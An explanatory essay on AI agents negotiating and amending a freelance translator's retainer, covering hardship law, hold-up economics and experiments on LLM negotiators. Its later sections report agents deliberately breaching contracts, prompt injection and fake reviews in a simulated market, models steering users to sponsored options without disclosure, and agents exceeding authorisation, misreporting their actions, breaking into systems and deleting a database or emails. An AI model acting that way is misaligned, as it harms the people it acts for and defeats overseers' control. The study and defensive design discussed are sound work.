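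Article 1195 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, similarly lets a party ask for new terms if an unforeseeable change has made performance excessively expensive and that party hadn't accepted the risk. The party must keep performing during the talks. If the two sides can't agree within a reasonable time, either can ask a judge to revise the contract or end it.

The translator's $64 offer falls far short of what either rule requires. The 1994 commentary on the UNIDROIT Principles suggested that a 50% change in cost or value would probably qualify, which for her would mean a going rate of about $90. Later editions dropped the figure. If better translation software halved the value of her work, a client might argue that the rules applied, but anyone who signed a translation contract in 2026 would struggle to call that change unforeseeable.

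Her own formula could also count against her. If the index rises by 60% and the limit keeps her at $68, the client can argue that she accepted the risk of any increase beyond that. The framework should state whether the parties will renegotiate when the index moves far outside the range.

### Which version applies

A contract that changes several times a year needs a better record than a folder of emails. The agents could keep a list like this:

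| Version | Agreed | Covers documents sent from | Rate | Delivery | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June | 1 June | $60 | 4 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 24 September | 1 October | $63.50 | 2 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 10 December | 1 January | $63 | 2 days | 15 days |

The third column prevents arguments about work that is already under way. Suppose the client sends a document on 29 September, and the translator spends four hours on it in September and two in October. Version 1 covers the document, so she earns $360 and has until 3 October to deliver it. If version 2 covered all work done from 1 October, she would earn $367. If version 2 covered all invoices sent from that date, she would earn $381. And if the new delivery time applied to documents she already had, this one would be due on 1 October.

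The agents should keep old versions, because a dispute in March about a document from November depends on the terms in force in November. Each version should also contain the complete terms. An amendment that only replaces "30 days" with "15" depends on every earlier version, and becomes hard to interpret if one of them proves invalid because an agent exceeded its mandate. Before a new version takes effect, the two agents should check that they hold identical text. If the contract sets the rate by a formula, a change under that formula needs no amendment, but the agents should still record the new rate and its start date.

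The translator needs something shorter. For version 2, her agent could write: "From 1 October you earn $63.50 an hour instead of $60, which adds $70 a month. Documents are due in two days instead of four. Nothing else changes." Ordinary code should take the figures from the signed version and check that nothing else has changed, because language models often misstate contract terms. If the summary gives her the wrong deadline, the client can still rely on the text her agent signed.

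### Consenting to terms nobody has read

The translator may never read version 3. Courts usually go by what a person's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable observer, whatever that person privately thought. The contracts scholar Hoffman discusses Toomey's argument about "zombie contracts", which language models produce without anyone meaning them. If only appearances mattered, courts would have to enforce these too. Toomey thinks they shouldn't, which suggests that courts look at appearances mainly because they distrust what people later claim to have meant. Hoffman largely agrees. On that view, the mandate the translator signed should matter a great deal, since it is good evidence of what she wanted before any dispute began.

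The usual reply to the worry about consent is that people already seldom read standard terms. In a 1997 American case, a customer ordered a computer by phone without being told about an arbitration clause. The court still held him to the clause, since a contract "need not be read to be effective". Casey and Niblett use the case to argue that people can also agree to let software fill in terms later. In a 1999 lecture, *Humans, Computers, and Binding Commitment*, Radin had already contrasted contracts based on consent with contracts treated as one of the product's features.

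This reply is probably a good guide to what courts will do, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A phone company's terms are the same for millions of customers, so a journalist or regulator can read them on everyone's behalf. After two agents have revised the retainer six times, it may be unlike any other contract, and possibly no human has read it. But the translator set the limits on her rate, payment and hours, which is more than most people do with standard terms, so her consent to a new rate within those limits seems real enough. Her consent to a new liability clause would be much weaker if her agent accepted it without asking her.

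Casey and Niblett are more cautious about consumers, because a business could hide abusive terms in its code or exploit data that only it has. They want courts to look closely at who supplied the software and whether one side could manipulate it. *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* argues that a contract nobody understands is a problem contract law should address, even if all its terms are fair and everyone reads them. A summary like the one for version 2 would partly solve that problem.

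AI also makes it much easier for people to find out what their contracts mean. Hoffman suggests in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* that firms may respond by spelling out every exclusion and procedure, so that customers have fewer ambiguities to exploit. The translator's agent would then have more to read, and she would have even less reason to read the contract herself.

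## Keeping the contract, and what constant renegotiation costs

Agents that can reopen the retainer every month make the translator's income less predictable. They also make her less willing to spend time or money on the relationship, even if neither side breaks a promise.

### Learning the client's terminology

Suppose the client makes medical devices and describes them in terms that no other client uses. Learning these terms would cost the translator $500 in unpaid time. Her translations would then be worth $900 more to the client over the seven months left in the retainer, because its staff would have fewer mistakes to correct. The benefit exceeds the cost by $400, so both sides could gain.

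But suppose the agents can reopen the price as soon as she has finished. Her $500 is gone whether or not they reach a deal, so it no longer affects what either side would accept. They have only the $900 to divide. If they split it equally she gets $450, which is $50 less than she spent. Her agent can work this out in advance and advise her not to learn the terminology, and the $400 is lost. Economists call this the hold-up problem. She should invest only if

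s × V > C

where s is her share of the value after bargaining, V is the value the investment creates and C is its cost. Here she needs more than 56% of the $900.

Fixing the rate at $60 doesn't help, because the client would then get the whole $900 and she would get nothing for her effort. She needs a raise that both sides agree to before she starts. An extra $5 an hour for the remaining 140 hours would pay her $700 and leave each side $200 better off. That works only if the client can't take the raise back once she knows the terminology. Paying her for the learning itself would be difficult because, although the client can see whether her translations have improved, neither side could easily prove to a court how much she had studied.

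Her agent could do the same thing to the client. If the client lets its other translator go before a product launch, her agent might ask for $80 an hour the week before the launch. The client might pay, but it would probably keep a second translator from then on, which would cost it money and leave her with less work.

### When both sides need a change

Ruling out renegotiation would protect her investment, but it could be expensive. Suppose the client postpones a launch and has nothing for her to translate in March. It still owes her $1,200 for 20 hours, and she has to keep those hours free, although someone else would pay her $1,000 for them. If the contract can change, the client could pay her $700 to release it from that month. She would earn $1,700 instead of $1,200, and the client would save $500. A ban on changes would lose them this combined gain of $1,000 to protect the $400 from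 the terminology, so on these figures the ban is worth having only if the chance of such a month is below 40%.

The ban would also be hard to keep, because in March both sides would want to drop it. In Oliver Hart and John Moore's 1988 model of this problem, the parties can't write a contract for everything that matters or stop themselves from renegotiating later. Each expects to share the benefit of its investment with the other, so each invests too little.

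Other economists found ways around this result. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, showed that a simple contract is enough to protect investment if courts can verify whether the seller delivered. The contract lets the seller choose whether to deliver and sets a payment for each choice. Aaron Edlin and Stefan Reichelstein found that ordinary damages for breach can also protect investment. But these solutions work for investments that benefit the investor directly. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch showed in 1999 that when an investment benefits the other side, a contract that the parties can renegotiate may be no better than no contract.

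The translator's terminology is an example of this harder case because it improves the client's documents. If it only made her faster, replacing her hourly retainer with a fixed price per document would solve the problem. She would then keep the time she saved instead of billing fewer hours.

### People feel bound by a price that AI agents ignore

In experiments, contracts have protected investment between people better than the theory predicts. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), 960 participants played a game in which a seller could spend 8 euros to adapt a product to one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from 10 euros to 22. In some versions, the buyer had an option to buy at 15 euros.

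If the option is the buyer's only chance to buy, the seller should adapt the product. The buyer will pay 15 euros for something worth 22 but not for something worth 10, so the seller earns 7 euros after spending 8 on adapting it. If the buyer can instead let the option lapse and make a new offer, it can offer 1 euro. The seller should accept, because it has already spent the 8 euros and has nobody else to sell to, so a seller who expects this won't adapt the product.

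Many people adapted anyway, perhaps because they expected the buyer to treat the agreed price as fair. Hart and Moore later proposed that a contract is a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, also found experimentally that an initial contract significantly affected how people renegotiated.

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,440 games of the same kind, played by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 96 business settings, with amounts in thousands of dollars. The table compares how often sellers invested.

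| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, but the buyer may offer a new price | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option, with no new offer allowed | 90.9% | 100% |

Investment also stayed at zero when the researchers mentioned $15,000 as a customary but non-binding price. When they asked buyer agents what they would offer for a unit worth $22,000 that the seller had already adapted, none offered more than $1,000.

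The researchers had told the agents to maximize profit, but a further 1,152 games comparing agents with and without that instruction showed that it made no difference to investment. They also changed the numbers so that adapting would only add to the seller's costs, and no seller adapted. The agents therefore weren't simply repeating a textbook rule that options protect investment.

The game is much harsher than the translator's situation. The buyer made one final offer, the seller couldn't counter it, and the two never met again. The translator's agent could make a counter-offer, and the client might need her next year. Yao and colleagues did allow renegotiation, but only once, not over months of revisions to the same contract. Still, even equal bargaining power would get her only $450 for the terminology. A human client might feel obliged to give her the promised $5 raise, but she shouldn't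 count on the client's agent to feel the same.

She would do better if she could set the price after investing. In a separate test, the investing agent faced a pricing program and could sometimes set the price itself. When Opus and Sol could do so, they chose the most profitable investment every time. In the same position, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave up about 65% of the attainable profit when it had only the rules, mostly by naming prices that were bad for itself.

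### Do agents keep their contracts?

The buyer agents in that experiment broke no promises, since an option gives the buyer a right to buy but no duty to. An agent strictly instructed to honour its contracts could therefore still hold up the translator. Breach is a different problem. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, counts an agreement as abandoned when an agent publicly commits to something and then acts differently without giving warning, retracting the commitment or renegotiating it. By this definition, the client's agent hasn't abandoned anything if it writes "could we pay you two weeks late this month?", but the payment is still legally due on day 30 unless the translator agrees.

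In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) tested both making and keeping contracts in a simulation called ContractSim. In the first stage, a customer and a caterer have up to 50 rounds to agree on prices, deliveries and payments for pizza, pasta and soup. They write the contract in ordinary language and can add any clauses they like. In the second stage, they carry out a contract over 11 weeks. In six of those weeks the customer decides how much to pay, and in the other five the caterer buys ingredients and delivers food. In the harder versions, ingredient prices change at random, some deliveries arrive short and some stock spoils.

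In the first stage, the researchers ran 162 negotiations, pairing Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in every combination. All but three ended in agreement, and 84.9% of the contracts benefited both sides. The agents did well when nothing was uncertain. In the hardest version, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that were good for both sides on average. In that version, a simple program that made concessions according to a formula, without revealing its private information, generally did better than the language models.

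One reason was that the agents seldom added contingency clauses. The simulation could handle several, such as letting the caterer make up a missed delivery the following week, or letting the customer deduct its value from the next payment. The equivalent in the retainer would be a clause that carries unused hours into the next month. Agents told to consider such clauses added more of them, but this did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep. The translator may therefore do better to use a few tested clauses from her provider than to tell her agent to "think about what could go wrong".

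For the second stage, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves so that bad negotiating wouldn't affect the results, then ran 4,860 games. The other side was always a program. One version of it kept the contract for as long as the AI agent did. The table shows how often each agent was the first to break a contract with this cooperative partner.

| Agent | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
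| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

Some breaches by caterers were bad luck, since even a program designed to comply failed in about 3% of games. But the agents broke contracts almost as often when the contracts were easy to keep. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning, aided by a language model, classified 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate.

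GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better than the 90% figure suggests. It kept to the contract in about five out of six payment weeks, and typically withheld the last payment once it had all the food. Withholding it raised its total payoff by about 6.5% compared with a customer that always complied. In the translator's case, this would be like a client paying eleven invoices and ignoring the twelfth. Claude, as a caterer, sometimes stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

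The agents' instructions to maximize their own payoff encouraged this behaviour, and the simulation had no courts, refunds or later dealings. The agents also couldn't contact each other after signing, so a caterer facing a sudden rise in costs had to take the loss or break the contract. A real caterer would first ask for a different price. The results therefore show what these models do when breaking a promise increases their payoff and nobody has told them not to. An agent acting for a business that the translator can sue is in a somewhat different position.

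Simple instructions sharply reduced first breaches, to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. The researchers told some agents to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side did, and others that a breach might lose them future contracts. The agents also earned less, and caterers who received both instructions earned well below the program that complied. If the translator's agent is careful about keeping its word, it may need to charge enough to cover the bad months.

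Even the agents that broke contracts stopped performing in at least 89% of games where the other side failed to perform. This is a sensible defense against a cheat, but it would be dangerous if the translator's agent mistook a delayed bank transfer for a breach and stopped delivering her translations.

### Contracts in code and contracts in words

If agents can't be relied on to keep a promise, software could carry it out for them. Wyse and colleagues tested this with CT-Bench, their version of the board game in which players need each other's coloured chips. Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves instead of swapping chips at once. Without contracts, they failed to keep 32% of these promises, with averages ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model. Some had run out of chips, and others simply didn't pay.

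The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them, neither player can reach the goal without the other. Six models, all older than those in ContractSim, each played against a copy of itself. Before playing, the two players could negotiate a contract about who would pay for which squares. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into a short list of squares, payers and colours, and both players had to approve it. Code then transferred each chip. In the other version, the negotiation itself, in ordinary language, served as the contract. A language model judge reread it at every turn and decided whether it covered the move.

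Both players finished in 79% of games with the coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the natural-language one. The last figure is surprising, because the judge enforced those contracts too, and both kinds covered roughly 1.3 of the two squares each player needed. The players therefore had to make further deals during the game. With a coded contract they proposed an average of 3.0 per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 under a natural-language contract. When they refused a deal, players said the contract already covered what they needed 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones.

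A plausible explanation is that a list of two squares makes it obvious that a third is missing, while a long friendly conversation makes everything seem settled. That would be another reason to finish each negotiation with a single document of exact terms. The result isn't strong evidence that contracts written in words are worse than none, because the models were old, most played each board only once, and the natural-language "contract" was an unedited conversation rather than a carefully drafted clause.

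Coded contracts also helped the weaker side. On another 40 boards, only one player could finish alone. The dependent player scored 68% more with a coded contract than without one, and the stronger player did about as well either way. The translator is usually the weaker side, so she may have more to gain than the client from terms that take effect automatically.

The game suited code unusually well because the board never changed. Wyse and colleagues warn that coded contracts may do worse in volatile settings, where nobody can foresee every outcome. Suppose the retainer's code deducts 10% from the translator's fee for any document that arrives after two days. The client's portal goes down for an evening, and she uploads a finished translation three hours late. The code still deducts the money because nobody wrote an exception for portal failures. A person reading "the Translator will deliver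 within two days, unless the Client prevents it" would know not to deduct it. In CT-Bench, a player who had promised a chip and no longer had it, for whatever reason, immediately dropped to zero points.

Code is therefore best for terms that depend only on numbers and dates, such as the rate and the payment deadline. For other terms, a person must be able to stop an automatic deduction while the two sides work out what happened. Neither CT-Bench nor ContractSim let the agents renegotiate a contract after agreeing to it, so neither tested whether agents could resolve such disputes themselves.

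### Limits on reopening the terms

The simplest way to protect the translator's investment is to fix her rate for a while. Suppose the client agrees to the $5 raise but can reopen it after a set number of hours, and the agents then split the remaining value equally. She gains $5 for each protected hour and about $3.21 for each hour after that. She breaks even if the raise lasts for 28 hours of work, or about six weeks. The 60-day notice period already protects 40 hours, which puts her $21 ahead, unless the retainer also lets the agents reset the rate every month. If the raise is protected for six months, she comes out $164 ahead.

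The length of the lock should depend on what she has to recover. A single rule such as "no changes for six months" would also stop the two sides from adjusting to a March without work. They could lock only the raise that pays for the terminology and leave hours and dates open. They could also review the contract on two set dates a year, and at other times only after an event it names, such as a month without work. An adjustment by a formula that both sides accepted at the start wouldn't count as reopening the contract, because they knew the formula when they decided what to invest.

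Another possibility is to charge a fee to the side that asks to renegotiate. The client gains $200 from the terminology if it leaves the raise alone and $450 if it reopens the price immediately, so a fee of more than $250, payable to the translator, would make reopening pointless. The client would still pay the fee to get out of March, because that change is worth $500 to it. This is close to what the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser called levelled commitment contracts, in which either side can withdraw by paying a sum set in advance. Somebody has to choose that sum, though, and a fee that is too small doesn't protect the translator, while a large one blocks useful changes unless she agrees to waive it.

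The agent's mandate can help too. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by sending a representative who has no power to make concessions. If the translator's mandate says that her agent can't accept less than the agreed raise, and the client can check this, the client's agent has little reason to keep asking. The client can still email her directly, but a single email is easier for her to ignore than forty would be for her agent. If both sides limit their agents this way, however, the agents may be unable to agree even on changes that would benefit both sides.

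### Penalties, reputation and deposits

Limits on reopening do nothing about a client that simply doesn't pay. A penalty can, if the client expects to have to pay it. Withholding the last invoice stops being worthwhile when

q × (D + F) > D

where D is the debt, F is the penalty and q is the chance that the translator manages to collect. With a $1,200 invoice and a 60% chance, the penalty has to be more than $800. With a 90% chance, $134 is enough. Making it easier to collect is therefore worth more than writing a frightening clause, and an agent that keeps the delivery records and prepares a small claim could raise q considerably. Large penalties may also be unenforceable. English courts won't enforce a penalty for breach that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest, and American courts have a similar rule.

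The prospect of future work can discourage breach without a court. Sajja and Zimmermann prove a version of a standard result in game theory for two parties who make contracts with each other again and again. If one breach ends cooperation for good, keeping the contract is worthwhile when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here δ is the value of the next round relative to this one, T is the gain from cheating once, R is the gain from a round in which both comply, and P is the gain from each round after cooperation ends. Suppose the translator's work is worth $70 an hour to the client. Each month the client gains $200 (R) by paying her or $1,400 (T) by taking the work without paying, and it gains nothing (P) once she stops working. The client should pay if it values next month at least 86% as much as this month. In the last month of a retainer that the client doesn't plan to renew, next month is worth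 nothing to it, and GPT-5.6 Sol withheld its payment at that point.

The proof assumes that the dealings have no known end and that both sides see every breach. The experiment didn't test this kind of reputation either, because the researchers told the agents they were in a repeated game when the game wasn't repeated. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) comes closer by having the same group of AI agents play a series of negotiations, so trust from one game can carry over to the next. Wyse and colleagues point out that AI agents can start and stop arbitrarily and may have no stable reputation to lose. A record of late payment should therefore follow the client, which can't start again as easily as its software can.

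An agent might also benefit from being known to keep its word. Sajja and Zimmermann show that if the other side can tell in advance how an agent will behave, committing to comply can be the agent's best plan, because nobody would sign with an agent that was going to cheat them badly. People can't inspect each other's intentions, but a provider could let outsiders test its agent. Being predictable doesn't deter small breaches, however. If the client skips the last of twelve invoices, the translator earns $13,200 for 240 hours, or $55 an hour. She could earn only $50 an hour elsewhere when she signed, so she might have accepted the retainer even if she had known the client would skip that invoice.

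A deposit deals with the last invoice more directly. The client could place $1,200 with a neutral company when the retainer starts. If the client neither pays nor disputes an invoice within 45 days, the company pays the translator from the deposit, so the client gains nothing by withholding the last payment. If the client could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, the deposit costs it $60 a year. The translator could instead ask for the last month's pay in advance, which would be cheaper to arrange, but the client would then have to trust her to do the work, and the caterers in ContractSim also stopped performing when doing so was no longer profitable.

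The company holding the deposit needs a rule for disputes, because the client's agent could object to every invoice to delay payment. The contract could require a specific reason for each objection, such as the document and the error, and send any other objection to a person to decide. The deposit also won't recover the $500 she spends on learning the terminology if the client uses its right to give notice. To protect that money, she needs a contract that locks in the raise or sets a fee for reopening it, and she needs it before she starts learning.

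## Errors, manipulation and misaligned action

Suppose the translator finds that her retainer now pays $69 an hour after 60 days, although her mandate allows no more than 45. Her agent may have misread the payment date, or the client may have talked the agent into it. The provider may have set up the agent to favour clients who pay late, because it sells cash advances to freelancers who are waiting for their money. Or the agent may have understood the limit and signed anyway, because $69 looked like a good result. She waits 60 days in every case, but the remedies differ. A model that reads more carefully could prevent the first error, but it wouldn't stop a provider from setting up the agent to serve its own interests.

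### Honest errors

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate the prices of real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the buyer's agent had a budget and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. They had instructions to reject any deal above the budget or below the wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds and with five budgets. The lowest budget was 20% below the wholesale cost, so no deal could suit both sides and the agents should have ended the negotiation without one.

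| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Buyers' agents went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, which is when a user is least able to absorb the extra cost. Agents with large budgets settled too early, and the average discount they won was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. A translator's agent authorized to accept as little as $60 might similarly settle for $61. Other agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

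Weak agents cost sellers more than they cost buyers. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from a weaker model, it paid 7% to 14% less than when it bought from a copy of itself. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid only 1% to 2% more. The translator is a seller, so a weak agent could cost her more than it would cost a buyer. But the average payment was over $1.2 million, so houses must dominate these percentages, and an hourly rate may behave differently.

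Newer models seldom cross a limit that their instructions state clearly. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4, buying from a seller that begged for a quick sale, went over budget in 0.39% of cases without extended reasoning and never with it. Similarly, Liang and Xu found that loss-making deals were common among their weakest models and absent among their strongest.

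Agents still often make bad deals within the limits. GPT-5.4 kept only about 40% of the available gain when it reached a deal with the begging seller, while a model trained for bargaining kept 70%. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested agents on 160 negotiating tasks and found that they agreed easily but missed deals that would have been worth more to the parties combined. Claude came close to the highest combined value in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's results were both efficient and fairly divided.

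An agent can also negotiate well and then carry out the deal wrongly. In an example from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents had to share ten units of stone. One proposed taking six and leaving four, and the other accepted. The first agent then took all ten, the order exceeded the supply, and both earned nothing. Judging by the transcript, this seems to have been a mistake rather than a betrayal, since the first agent lost out too. The translator's agent could similarly agree to 20 hours in March and then book 30.

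The code that checks each deal against her mandate can also catch errors like these if it compares every invoice or booking with the signed text. This should stop every breach of a numerical limit, provided the code has the right numbers. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, but they deliberately left such controls out of their experiment. Their figures therefore show how much a check would have to catch, but don't measure how well one works in practice. The check also doesn't stop an agent from accepting $61 from a client who would have paid $67.

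### Manipulation by the counterparty

The sellers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment often learned a buyer's budget by asking for it. The buyers had instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, but many revealed it early in the conversation. The sellers then quoted prices close to that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. Similarly, if the client's agent asks for the least the translator would accept and her agent answers "$60", she won't get $67.

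Plain persuasion can work as well as a technical trick. Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI agent running a shop in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Agents can also pressure each other into bad deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that leading models broke their own limits in under 1% of negotiations where a worthwhile deal existed. Where none existed, aggressive agents pushed their opponents into accepting a loss. A low error rate in friendly tests may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will perform against a determined client.

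Prompt injection goes further than ordinary persuasion because the attacker's text is disguised as an instruction from someone the agent should obey. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Assistant agents looked for restaurants or building contractors for customers, and other agents replied on behalf of the businesses. Some businesses made up awards or customer reviews, or invented health scares about their rivals. Others planted text meant to override the assistants' instructions.

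Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all attempts to manipulate it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, although strong prompt injections sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. The small open models also paid dishonest businesses more when those businesses invented awards and reviews. A provider that uses a small model to save money may therefore end up with one that the client can fool.

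All the models favored the first proposal they received, a bias that even an honest business could exploit. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. They warn that businesses might then compete on speed instead of price or quality. When assistants received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

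The translator usually negotiates with one client, so she has no rival proposals to compare. Her agent might still accept the client's first reply without countering, or renew the retainer before a better client has answered. A rule in code could require one counter-offer before any acceptance, or hold a renewal until a set date. The models in the experiment are about a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to accept the first proposal. But Sonnet 4.5, which was so hard to deceive, accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions, so resistance to manipulation doesn't seem to prevent hasty acceptance.

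The best way to protect a private limit is to keep it from the model that writes to the client. Code can hold the $60 minimum and reject any draft acceptance below it. A similar separation helps against prompt injection. The model that reads the client's emails shouldn't be able to choose what the agent does next or use its signing key. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a design, CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from changing the agent's planned steps. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That is a modest loss for an agent that signs contracts, although false information in an email can still mislead the agent.

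Asking the translator to approve the result is not a fully reliable safeguard. In a synthetic test in *The Illusion of Choice*, people and AI agents received advice from a system with poisoned sources and instructions to present the evidence misleadingly. Accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points for the people and 28 for the agents. If a fake market survey misleads the translator's agent, the agent's summary will probably mislead her too. She should at least see the client's own words and the source of each important figure.

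### Divided loyalty

The provider may also have an interest in the outcome. It might earn a fee for each completed deal, which would reward quick agreements over good ones, or the client might be a much bigger customer of the same provider.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models favour whoever pays. They set up a flight-booking assistant whose standing instructions suggested, but did not require, that it prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. It had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a test of disclosure, even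 Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time.

The travel blog View from the Wing objects in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the models were only following instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. The experiment doesn't show that any company steers its customers this way. But the translator can't see her provider's instructions, so if the model follows them this readily, she has to rely on the provider's honesty.

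Favouritism has already appeared in real products, though in programming rather than contract negotiation. For *The Quiet Bundling*, Free Systems asked two coding agents to add AI features to software. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, chose Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex nearly always chose OpenAI's. When the researchers told the agents that the rival's tools were better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's in 88% of runs. The same Claude model without Claude Code's built-in instructions did so in 16%.

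The researchers also asked the agents to appoint a judge for tasks such as contract arbitration. Claude Code appointed Claude 92% of the time, even after a recommendation to use a competitor, while the bare model did so 7% of the time. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models preferred whichever company matched their assigned identity. However, Free Systems found no meaningful bias when the agents graded code. If the retainer lets an AI model settle disputes, the translator and her client should choose the model themselves.

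A provider can influence the outcome even earlier, through the questions its agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated shopping assistant. If the assistant asks only about a feature in which the sponsor's product excels, an honest recommender with no information about the sponsorship can still choose the wrong product. The translator's agent could ask how much she values a high rate but never ask how much she minds waiting for payment. An honest recommendation based on her answers would then favor the $69 offer, and the provider could sell her an advance on her payment.

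Asking for a table works surprisingly well against open favouritism. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four sponsorship experiments on 12 models and found that a user's request of about 30 tokens (word fragments) removed the favouritism in all of them. It didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, such as the predatory loans that GPT-5.1 recommended in 71% of Wu and colleagues' tests. The translator could ask for a table of every offer, showing the rate, payment date, hours, rights and any fee to the provider. She should choose the columns herself, because the provider might leave out a term. Paying the provider a flat fee, with a contractual ban on commissions from clients, would also remove some of its reasons to mislead her.

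### Going beyond the mandate

A loyal, well-informed agent can still do something its principal has forbidden because doing so helps it finish the job. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra partly for this reason. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

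Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the decision. The model had become better at persisting until a task was complete, and Jain said it was hard to balance that persistence against staying within limits. The translator wants the same balance in her agent. An agent that gives up when the client first says no is useless to her, but one that tries to get around every refusal may also try to get around her 45-day limit.

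Other developers and users had similar trouble in 2026, including two cases in which nobody had attacked the agents. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation, "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at the car-rental software company PocketOS that ran into a login problem during routine work. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's main database.

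In the incident closest to contract work, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw read her inbox and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she agreed. It had followed that rule for weeks in a small test inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) explains that the rule seems to have disappeared when the agent condensed her much larger real inbox to fit the model's memory. It began deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. The translator's agent would also spend months reading a growing mailbox, and it could lose its rule to ask first in the same way if that rule exists only in the model's instructions.

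SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That rate can't be applied directly to the translator's amendments, because such rates depend heavily on how much the test rewards overstepping and which tools it supplies. An agent with access to one mailbox and one signing key has far fewer ways to do damage than one that writes and runs programs. The pressure to overstep is more relevant to her case than the percentage, because negotiation constantly puts a better result just outside a limit, as with the $69 offer.

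An agent under that pressure could grant the client a wider liability clause in return for the rate, invent a rival offer, or use a password from an old email to look up the client's budget in its portal. A signing service that rejects anything outside the mandate prevents the agent from granting the wider clause, but not from inventing an offer or using the password. The translator should therefore keep passwords out of any mailbox the agent can search, and use code to compare claims about rival offers with the emails they supposedly came from. She also needs a way to use her phone to cut off the agent without its cooperation.

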